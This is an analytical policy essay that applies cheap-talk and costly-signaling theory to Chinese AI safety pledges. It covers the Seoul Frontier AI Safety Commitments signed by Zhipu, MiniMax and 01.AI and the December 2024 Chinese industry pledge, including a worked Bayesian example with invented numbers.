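# Are China's AI Safety Commitments Credible Signals or Cheap Talk?

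## What makes a promise about AI safety believable

Since 2024, Chinese AI companies, scientists and officials have made many public promises and statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Most concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability available at the time, and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means harm on a very large scale, for example from AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks or from AI that escapes human control. American policymakers and analysts disagree about how much these statements reveal about the speakers' intentions.

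The disagreement matters because the two views lead to opposite policies. If Beijing and the Chinese laboratories fear a catastrophe as much as they claim, China and the United States could both hold back the most dangerous work and gain from each other's restraint. If the fear is only talk, an American laboratory that slows down gives a rival time to catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, addressed this worry in a June 2026 proposal. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported the company's suggestion that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that global peers agreed and someone could set up a means of enforcement.

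For decades, economists and international relations scholars have studied the general problem that arises when one party knows its own intentions, another does not, and the first may have reasons to lie. Their work provides terms for judging promises and explains why promises of restraint are especially hard to judge.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. It can still be true, and listeners can sometimes learn from it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, a demanding one that requires high ability and an easy one that suits someone of low ability. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low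 ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe what she tells it. In a second version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

A pledge on AI safety is usually weak evidence of concern, because a Chinese laboratory that worries about catastrophe and one that does not would both like American officials to think that they worry. That belief might bring looser restrictions on chips, easier access to foreign customers or slower American competitors. A statement is more believable when neither side seems to gain from a false one, as when a Chinese researcher warns an American colleague that a common test fails to detect a dangerous capability. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which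 the interests of speaker and listener partly overlap. Talk can then carry some information, but only roughly, and it becomes less precise as the temptation to exaggerate grows. Farrell and Rabin advise listeners to start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

A costly signal is an act or promise that a sincere sender would find worthwhile and an insincere one mostly would not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands by making a promise or threat that will bring punishment later if they break it. In Fearon's account, that punishment is an audience cost, the loss of standing a leader suffers with those watching when he breaks his word. Or they can sink costs by taking an action, such as mobilizing troops, whose expense they cannot recover whatever happens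 next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon himself found the result on bluffing puzzling, because the logic that rules it out does not always seem to operate in real crises.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost.

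| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | None; the money is gone either way |
| Reducible | At the time of the signal | The sender recovers some or all of the price |
| Installment | Later, once or in a series | None, as long as the sender goes on paying |
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing; only a breach is costly |

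All four occur in AI. A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as an example of tying hands. The commitment costs the developer nothing beyond the tests if it runs them, but if it skips them and someone finds out, it may lose customers and staff. The commitment is more binding if the developer also writes it into its contracts, because a customer can then sue.

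Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an example of a sunk cost. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and the tests it underwent, but gave access only to selected technology partners because the model was so capable at cyber attacks. Anthropic cannot recover any sales it gave up in the meantime. The size of that sacrifice is debatable. Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or hyping its products by calling them dangerous. If withholding a model also advertises it, an insincere company might withhold one too, so the relevant cost is the lost sales minus whatever the company gains by withholding the model.

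Installment costs on CSET's list include sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. Quek stresses one weakness of such costs, that the sender can stop incurring them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI more capable than humans. The team it formed broke up in less than a year, and critics complained that the team had not received the promised share. Quek proposes backing such installments with some form of tying hands, so that missing one carries a penalty.

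Reducible costs, the least familiar kind, are paid up front and partly recovered if the promise is kept. A laboratory that invests in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect, has to pay its researchers immediately. It recovers part of the money through easier testing and fewer accidents if it inspects its models before release, and much less if it never does. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper from two AI policy institutes, Patell and Guest (2026) propose a purer version, in which the party making a promise places assets in escrow, gets them back if it keeps its word and forfeits them otherwise. They concede that such an arrangement has almost no precedent for promises of restraint.

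Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatens a Country Z with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, and credibility jumped only at 10. Reducible costs added credibility even at 2. This suggests that small costs often add almost no credibility. However, the participants were members of the public judging a threat between unnamed countries, so the result may not carry over to officials judging a safety promise from a rival, and American hawks and doves may interpret the same signal differently.

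### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese laboratory is serious about catastrophic risk, meaning willing to give up money or speed to reduce it. The laboratory then signs a pledge with no penalty for breaking it. The official believes that 90% of serious laboratories and 80% of unserious ones would sign such a pledge.

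Out of 1,000 laboratories like this one, 300 are serious, and 270 of those sign. Of the 700 unserious ones, 560 sign. Serious laboratories therefore account for 270 of the 830 signatures, or about 33%, so a signature raises the official's estimate that a laboratory is serious from 30% to about 33%.

Now suppose the pledge is burdensome enough that 90% of serious laboratories would still sign it but only 15% of unserious ones would. Again 270 serious laboratories sign, but now only 105 unserious ones do. A signature therefore raises the estimated probability that a laboratory is serious to 270 out of 375, or 72%.

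Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that shows where the difference comes from:

odds after = odds before × (share of serious labs that would send the signal ÷ share of unserious labs that would send it)

Before any pledge, the odds that a laboratory is serious are 3 to 7. A pledge multiplies those odds by the share of serious laboratories that would make it, divided by the share of unserious ones that would. For the free pledge this ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, which barely changes the odds. For the costly pledge it is 90 ÷ 15, or 6. Because only the ratio matters, a promise so demanding that 9% of serious laboratories and 1.5% of unserious ones would make it is exactly as informative, when a laboratory does make it, as the costly pledge.

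Refusing a free pledge can be more informative than signing one. Only 30 of the 170 laboratories that decline the free pledge are serious, so a refusal lowers the estimated chance that a laboratory is serious from 30% to about 18%. Signing more free pledges adds almost nothing to the estimate, because a laboratory that signs the first for publicity will sign the next nine for the same reason. If ten free pledges were independent pieces of evidence, signing all of them would raise the estimate to about 58%.

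Whether a 72% chance of sincerity is high enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the United States gains one unit from mutual restraint and loses two if it slows down while China cheats. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the chance that China is sincere exceeds two in three, so the costly pledge justifies it and the free one does not. An official who puts the loss at five units would want a chance above 83%, which neither pledge provides.

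The 15% figure is the weak point of the exercise because nobody observes it. An analyst has to estimate it by weighing what an unserious laboratory would gain from imitating a serious one against what it would have to give up.

### Why reassurance is harder to signal than resolve

Most of the theory of costly signals grew out of crises in which one state tries to convince another that it will fight. A safety promise aims instead to convince a rival that it has less to fear. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because reassuring acts require sacrifices even from honest senders.

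A state that mobilizes soldiers wastes its money only if it is bluffing, because a state that intends to fight gets some use out of them. A state that disarms to show peaceful intentions becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to third parties, even if it is sincere. An AI lab that holds back a strong model likewise loses customers and ground to competitors, however honest its motives. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes the same problem for AI developers in general. They can easily send signals that require little change in behavior, but signals that require larger sacrifices may be incompatible with staying competitive.

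Suppose, in the worked example, that the burden of signing deters half of the serious laboratories that would otherwise have signed, so that 45% sign instead of 90%, while the unserious share stays at 15%. A signature now raises the estimated probability that a laboratory is serious only to about 56%. A refusal lowers it to about 22%, even though more than half of the serious laboratories refuse.

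Tying hands should solve this problem, because an honest sender never breaks the promise and so never incurs the penalty. Yoder finds few pure cases of it in reassurance. Promises of peace have to hold for a long time, during which leaders and circumstances change. Audience costs are also weaker for these promises, because a public that distrusts a foreign rival has little reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise to that rival. He cites experiments in which audience costs were smaller for assurances than for threats, or absent. But Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that found audience costs can make assurances credible. There are also doubts about audience costs for threats. Quek quotes Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

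Patell and Guest add two difficulties that powerful AI makes worse. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival, so applying their argument to Chinese promises extends it.

The power-shift problem is that a signal has to hold for a future in which the sender may be much stronger. A laboratory that trails the frontier gives up nothing by promising never to release a model that could design a pathogen, because it cannot build such a model. The promise constrains the laboratory only once it can, and by then the gain from breaking the promise may have grown as well. Yoder describes the same problem with rising states in general. He writes that in the early 2000s some American observers pointed out that even a China with hostile aims had strong reasons to cooperate with American-led institutions while it was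 weaker, so its cooperation revealed little about what it would do later.

Let *c* be the cost of a signal, *s* what a serious sender gains from being believed, and *g* what an insincere sender gains from being believed and then breaking its word. A sunk cost tells the two apart only if *s* is greater than *c* and *c* is greater than *g*, because then only the serious sender finds the signal worthwhile. Patell and Guest argue that when the prize is decisive power over other countries, the aggressive state gains more from lulling its rivals than the restrained state does, so *g* is greater than *s* and the aggressive state will accept any cost the restrained state would. A commitment that ties the sender's hands imposes a cost only if the sender breaks its word, so *c* can in principle be as large as necessary. But *c* must still exceed *g*, and someone must be able to impose it. A state that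 has surpassed its rivals may care little what they think of it.

AI companies would gain less than decisive power by breaking most of their promises. A company that quietly skips a safety test saves perhaps a few weeks and some money, and the threat of embarrassment or a lost contract may well outweigh that. The argument about decisive power applies mainly to promises by governments, and to company promises about the most dangerous capabilities.

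The type-shift problem is that a sender's intentions can change. The standard models assume that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. In practice, new people take office, and the people in office change their aims, perhaps because power changes what they want. A sincere promise by the founder of a Chinese laboratory is reliable only while the founder controls the laboratory and the party lets him keep it. A new minister or higher officials can reverse a ministry's promise.

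Yoder, like Patell and Guest, leaves room for reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that the receiver need not be certain, and that it may be enough to lower its fear below the level at which it would take drastic action. Yoder mentions that the receiver can keep up limited containment whatever the other side does. A hostile sender then gains less from pretending to be benign, because it meets some opposition either way. On this reasoning, Chinese laboratories' safety pledges would be somewhat easier to believe if Washington kept a fixed core of its chip export controls regardless of what they pledged.

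### Companies, scientists, the party-state and the word *anquan*

Chinese statements about AI danger come from sources with different things to lose. A company can lose revenue, investors and the goodwill of regulators, and because it controls its own models, it can at least keep a promise about them. But CSET's study warns that a private company's incentives may differ from those of the state where it is headquartered, and that it may weigh costs differently from a government. A company's pledge is therefore poor evidence of what Beijing wants. Chinese military researchers have similarly confused American companies with the state, consistently treating the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest.

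Scientists can stake their reputations on a statement and, in a system where the state funds research, sometimes their careers. The risk grows as the statement departs further from the official line at the time, so a scientist who repeats that line has little to lose. Even a brave statement does not bind anyone who trains a model, although it may show what advice officials receive in private.

Only the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs, can bind every laboratory in the country by law. It is less clear whether anyone can hold the party-state to its promises. China has no opposition party or independent press to punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreigners. Audience costs may still exist there, since Quek cites several studies that found them relevant in authoritarian states as well as in democracies. Foreign governments are an audience too, and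 a state that breaks one agreement will find it harder to get the next.

The statements are also hard to interpret because Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In a Chinese document, AI *anquan* may refer to preventing a model from escaping human control, protecting it from hackers, guarding personal data, or stopping a chatbot from producing text that the party regards as a threat to its rule. Political security is a central part of the official meaning, and the national security doctrine that Xi Jinping set out in 2014 treats it as the foundation of other kinds of security. Translators have to choose one English word, and their choice may give an American reader the impression of either a shared fear of catastrophe or a censorship program.

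The ambiguity of *anquan* makes it harder to judge what a laboratory's spending shows. A laboratory that employs a hundred people on *anquan* spends real money, but if all of them filter political content, the spending is no evidence that the laboratory worries about biological weapons. Yoder treats this as a general barrier to reassurance, because observers often cannot tell which issue motivates an act, and a sender with hostile aims has good reason to keep them uncertain. His example is China's claims in the South China Sea, which could stem from natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares about some of these far more than others. For *anquan*, the remedy is to examine the particular tests, rules or staff and see which danger they address.

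### Three questions to ask of each promise

The first test of any Chinese promise is how much the sender gave up by making it, beyond what it would have given up anyway and minus any benefit from the promise, such as publicity or favor with regulators. A company that promises to do what the law already requires gives up nothing extra. The sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere sender in the same position would not have made it too.

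A promise's credibility also depends on whether outsiders can check it. Tying hands works only if they can, because nobody punishes a breach that nobody sees. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, a document that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone with the equipment can test a model with open weights, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has released for download. It is much harder for outsiders to establish that staff ran the tests the framework describes, or that the strongest model a company has shown is the strongest it has. Patell and Guest find the same problem on the American side. To trust a promise about AI systems, an adversary would have to believe both that the known systems are as described and that no unknown ones exist, and checking the second claim might require monitoring computing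 power across a whole country.

The last question is what the sender did after making the promise. Conduct over time is the best available guide to installments and to changes of intention, but it is easy to misread. A laboratory shows little by keeping a promise it has no reason to break, and its conduct becomes informative when keeping the promise first goes against its interests. A laboratory that does nothing after signing may have been insincere from the start, may have changed its mind or its management, or may not yet have built a model to which the promise applies.

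## The Seoul commitments signed by Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that AI developers made to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Three Chinese companies have signed them: Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and 01.AI, both from Beijing, and MiniMax, from Shanghai. The commitments are easier to judge than most Chinese statements about AI danger because every signer promised to publish a specific document by a set date.

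### How the list of signers grew

The Seoul meeting followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Four large developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

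On 21 May 2024, less than a month after that report, sixteen companies signed the new commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Signing immediately brought Zhipu some publicity, including a South China Morning Post article headlined *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024).

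Zhipu was still the only Chinese signer in January 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), an American think tank, wrote ahead of the Paris summit that it hoped more Chinese firms would join. On 7 February, the British government added two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the American companies Nvidia and Magic, bringing the list to twenty (MLex, 2025). The Paris summit, the deadline for publishing the promised document, was the following week.

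Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek never joined, although all four signed a similarly worded domestic industry pledge in December 2024. Their absence is only weak evidence that they are indifferent to catastrophic risk. A Chinese company may hesitate to make promises at a summit run by two American allies even if it takes the dangers seriously, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for some of those dangers without publishing the results.

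### What the signers promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists eight commitments. Signers agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples. These thresholds are red lines in the sense used here. Signers must describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

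Anthropic's policy shows how such a threshold is supposed to work. The company wrote down which capabilities would require more safeguards, and what those safeguards would be, before it had a model that might need them. One such capability is giving substantial help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the relevant threshold, so it released the model with stronger protection against theft of its weights and against users trying to bypass its restrictions.

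The remaining commitments concern continued investment, internal responsibility and openness to outsiders. To show that they had done all this, the signers promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit.

The commitments let signers withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit. Signers should still share that information with trusted parties such as their home governments, so Zhipu could give the Chinese government details that the US government never sees. Signers may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

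The definition of "frontier AI" gives a company that trails the leaders its best excuse for not complying. The commitments apply only to general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a laboratory could sign and then argue that none of its models qualified. The voluntary commitments that the White House collected from American developers in 2023 had the same problem at first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first round covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For the second round, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The Seoul text went back to comparing models with the best in the industry.

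None of this clearly excuses a signer for publishing no framework. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver were not leading the field either, and all four published one.

### The three Chinese signers have not published a framework

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025, found that none of the three Chinese signers had published a safety framework. It added that the failure was not specific to China, because eight of the twenty signers had not honored the commitment. The count relies on METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and keeps a public list of the frameworks, so the paper does not independently confirm METR's finding.

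METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve companies that have published such policies and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM has summarized its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total of eight counts IBM and Samsung along with the six.

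| Home of the signer | Signers | Published a framework | Did not publish one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Elsewhere outside China | 6 | 3 | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

All three Chinese signers failed, against five of the other seventeen. To see how surprising that is, suppose that the eight failures had fallen at random among the twenty companies. The chance that Zhipu would be one of them is 8 in 20. If it is, seven failures remain among nineteen companies, so the chance for MiniMax is 7 in 19, and the chance for 01.AI is then 6 in 18:

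8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 ≈ 0.049

A split this lopsided would arise by chance about 5% of the time. If IBM and Samsung get credit for their partial documents, only six failures remain and the probability falls to about 2%.

Neither number supports a firm conclusion. Three companies are a very small sample, and anyone who singles out the Chinese signers after seeing the list has a higher chance of finding a striking pattern than the 5% implies. American companies also did much better than everybody else. Without them, six of the nine remaining signers failed, and the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among those six is about 24%. That is too high to be evidence that Chinese signers behave differently from French, Korean or Emirati ones. Differences between the American laboratories, several of which already had such policies, and the other signers explain the table about as well as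 Chinese insincerity does.

The four companies that joined in February 2025 make a closer comparison, because they signed on the same day, a few days before the deadline. Magic and Nvidia now have frameworks, though Nvidia missed the deadline. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the companies that had not published. MiniMax and 01.AI had still not published frameworks as of METR's December 2025 list.

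There is more recent evidence on Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, sends developers a questionnaire and has seven experts grade them. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, and lists Zhipu as a signer without a published framework. Zhipu replied to the questionnaire that it had none "published (yet)".

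Zhipu had given a different answer in a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, describing its framework as published and implementation as in progress. METR had found no such document, and Zhipu's 2026 answer contradicts the claim. Whoever filled in the survey may have been thinking of an internal policy or the domestic pledge. The 2026 answer is more credible, because a company has little reason to admit falsely that it missed a deadline.

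Several other answers from 2025 are hard to evaluate for the same reason. Zhipu reported that before releasing its latest model, it had deliberately trained the model to be good at dangerous tasks to see how much harm a determined user could do with it. The areas tested included biology, chemistry, cyber attacks, persuasion and "political". OpenAI and xAI both said they had run no such tests. Zhipu also claimed to have a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model passed its threshold for unacceptable risk, which neither of the other two had. If these answers are accurate, Zhipu had done more to assess severe risks than its missing framework suggests. But outsiders can't tell when a company has reached a threshold it has never published. When asked how it planned to keep a future human-level AI under control, Zhipu said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because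 its models were not yet at that level.

Zhipu's safety staff seem to work mostly on immediate product safety. In 2026 the company reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical employees, whose work includes stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. Zhipu was also asked about longer-term research and listed none. However, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Signing required little of him, since nobody expects one company to enforce such a ban, but no corporate leader at the other eight companies in the index signed.

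There is less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI because the Future of Life Institute does not grade either company. METR could have missed a framework that appears only in a stock-exchange filing or on a Chinese-language company page, so its finding is less certain for these two than for Zhipu, which has confirmed it.

### How Western companies kept their promises

Most of the Western signers published the safety frameworks they had promised, so they have a better record on publication than the Chinese signers. Their record on the substance of the commitments is more mixed.

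Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments, which covered areas such as testing, protecting model weights and public reporting. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

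These scores probably understate what the companies did. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero wherever they found no public proof, and for most of the commitments the companies had not promised to provide any. A company may well guard its model weights carefully without describing how. Some commitments also fit certain signers poorly, because not all signers mainly develop models. Still, about seventeen months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and the White House had set up no way to check the rest.

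The frameworks published after Seoul are often thin as well. The French nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve of them against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every good practice found among its peers would have scored 54%. The commitments were often so vague that the graders could not have told whether a company had kept them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also noted a persistent gap between what companies published and what they did.

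So a Chinese company could have met the formal requirement with a modest document. Zhipu has more than ten people on its safety team and could surely have written one as detailed as the weakest of the twelve.

The promise to stop has weakened most in the West. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that a company that pauses alone may only lose ground to those that continue. According to Zhang and colleagues, METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute judged that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the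 companies had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

It is debatable whether Anthropic's retreat from its pledge breaks the Seoul commitments. Signers agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop a model whose risks they could not reduce, with no exception for competition. But they also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did. The Chinese signers cannot be accused of a similar retreat because they never published such a pledge. Critics can quote a company's published red lines when it changes them, so it attracts much more attention than a company that published none.

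### What signing cost, and what breaking the promise cost

Signing required almost nothing of the companies. Anthropic was already doing what it promised, having published its first safety policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI still had to write a framework, test against its thresholds and possibly hold back a model. In Quek's terms these are mostly installment costs, and the three companies have not visibly taken the first of these steps.

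In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, an American official began with a 30% estimate that a laboratory was serious, and a pledge alone raised it to 33%. Suppose he also thinks that 80% of serious signers and 50% of unserious ones would publish a framework within sixteen months. An unserious laboratory is then two and a half times as likely to fail to publish, so if a laboratory publishes nothing, his estimate falls to about 16%, lower than before it signed. This result depends heavily on the 80% figure. Some serious Chinese laboratories may think that setting red lines for catastrophic risk is the government's job, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute did criticize Zhipu for deferring entirely to official guidance. If only 60% of serious laboratories would publish, the estimate falls only to about 28%.

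The Seoul text sets no penalty for breach and provides for no inspector. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the British government's assurance that the commitments would ensure transparency and accountability. But the governments left checking to others, and two private bodies, METR and the Future of Life Institute, tracked which signers had delivered. The UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists one update since publication, which added the four late signers.

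That leaves audience costs, which can be measured roughly by comparing signers that failed to publish a safety framework with companies that never signed. On the Future of Life Institute's 2026 scale, where an A is worth 4.0, Zhipu scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba, which made no promise at Seoul, scored 0.87. Both got a D-minus for safety frameworks. Mistral, which signed but published no framework, scored 0.33, while DeepSeek, which had not signed, scored 0.47. The panel marked companies down for having no framework, and whether they had promised one seems to have made little difference. Anthropic kept first place despite the criticism over its pause pledge.

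Stronger penalties have come from legislation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in an international review of AI safety research that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These laws apply whether or not a company signed the Seoul commitments, and they make it much more expensive for the American signers to abandon their frameworks altogether.

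Chinese law contains no such requirement. Zhang and colleagues propose adding one to registration, the approval that a public generative AI service needs from China's internet regulator before launch. A company without a framework and a set of tests for catastrophic risk could not then launch its product, which would give Zhipu a commercial reason to finish the document it told the Future of Life Institute it had not yet published.

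## The domestic pledge of December 2024 and what its signers disclosed

Seven months after the Seoul summit, Chinese companies made similar promises at home. On 24 December 2024, seventeen of them signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge organized by a Chinese industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The signers included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. The pledge was the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI.

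### The Alliance and the ministry behind it

The Alliance is closer to the state than an American trade association would be. It works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the academy announced the pledge and that the ministry guides the Alliance.

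The ministry's involvement makes a signature harder to interpret. A company that depends on officials' goodwill may sign just to please them, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. But the ministry can also make trouble for a company that ignores its promise, whereas the companies that signed at Seoul had no audience whose disapproval could hurt them.

The academy followed up by asking the signers to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had organized their safety teams and which data sets they used to evaluate safety. It wanted to compile the best practices for the rest of the industry. It also referred the companies to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, although the pledge had no binding enforcement. Outsiders, however, gained no way to check what the companies reported to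 the academy.

The academy also tests models itself. It published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In July 2025 it released results for fifteen models from three of the signers: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably did worse. Most of the results the academy has reported are anonymous, so readers can learn that some Chinese models have serious weaknesses but usually not which company should fix them.

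### What the signers promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six commitments. In the preamble, the signers call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community". They published the pledge in English as well as Chinese, so winning trust abroad was openly one of its purposes.

In the commitment on safety teams, each company promises to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and to have specialists assess risks throughout a model's development and use. Each company also promises to "define realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate safety measures when it releases open-source models. A baseline could work like a red line, but the signers did not say what a baseline should contain or what a company must do when a model crosses it.

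The signers promised to red-team their models before each release or update, with experts simulating attacks on them. For large models, they prioritized testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are sensible tests for a product that banks and hospitals will use, but the signers did not mention testing whether models help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

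The two security commitments cover data and infrastructure. Signers will guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material used to train a model, and will encrypt operational data and restrict access to it. They will also monitor the hardware and software that run their AI, test them for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would want most of these measures to protect its trade secrets and customers, so agreeing to them is little evidence of its sincerity.

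Under the transparency commitment, signers promise to disclose their safety governance measures, clearly explain each model's capabilities and limits, and warn the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. They do not promise to publish test results.

The last commitment, on research, comes closest to addressing the fear that AI will escape human control. Signers pledged to study the risks of advanced applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, and in embodied AI, such as robots. They also pledged to share their findings with the public.

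| Subject | Alliance pledge, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release or update, with priority for reasoning and use in industry | Severe risks, before release and as appropriate before and during training |
| Red lines | "Baselines", left undefined | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples |
| If a model crosses one | No promise | In the extreme, no development or deployment |
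| Data and infrastructure | Detailed | Less detailed |
| Open-source models | Appropriate safety measures | No specific promise |
| Public document | No particular document or date | Safety framework by February 2025 |

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the promises are similar and the wording is sometimes identical. He says the red lines are missing because Beijing wanted AI to strengthen the economy and did not want to look as if it was regulating too heavily again after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic.

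The pledge's lack of a deadline matters almost as much as its lack of red lines. Zhipu's breach of its Seoul promise is clear because that promise had a deadline. Nobody can show a similar breach of the Alliance's pledge, since a company that has disclosed nothing can always say it will do so later. The Alliance revised the commitments in 2025, but the two analyses that disagree most sharply about the pledge are both about the original text.

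### Convergence or political control

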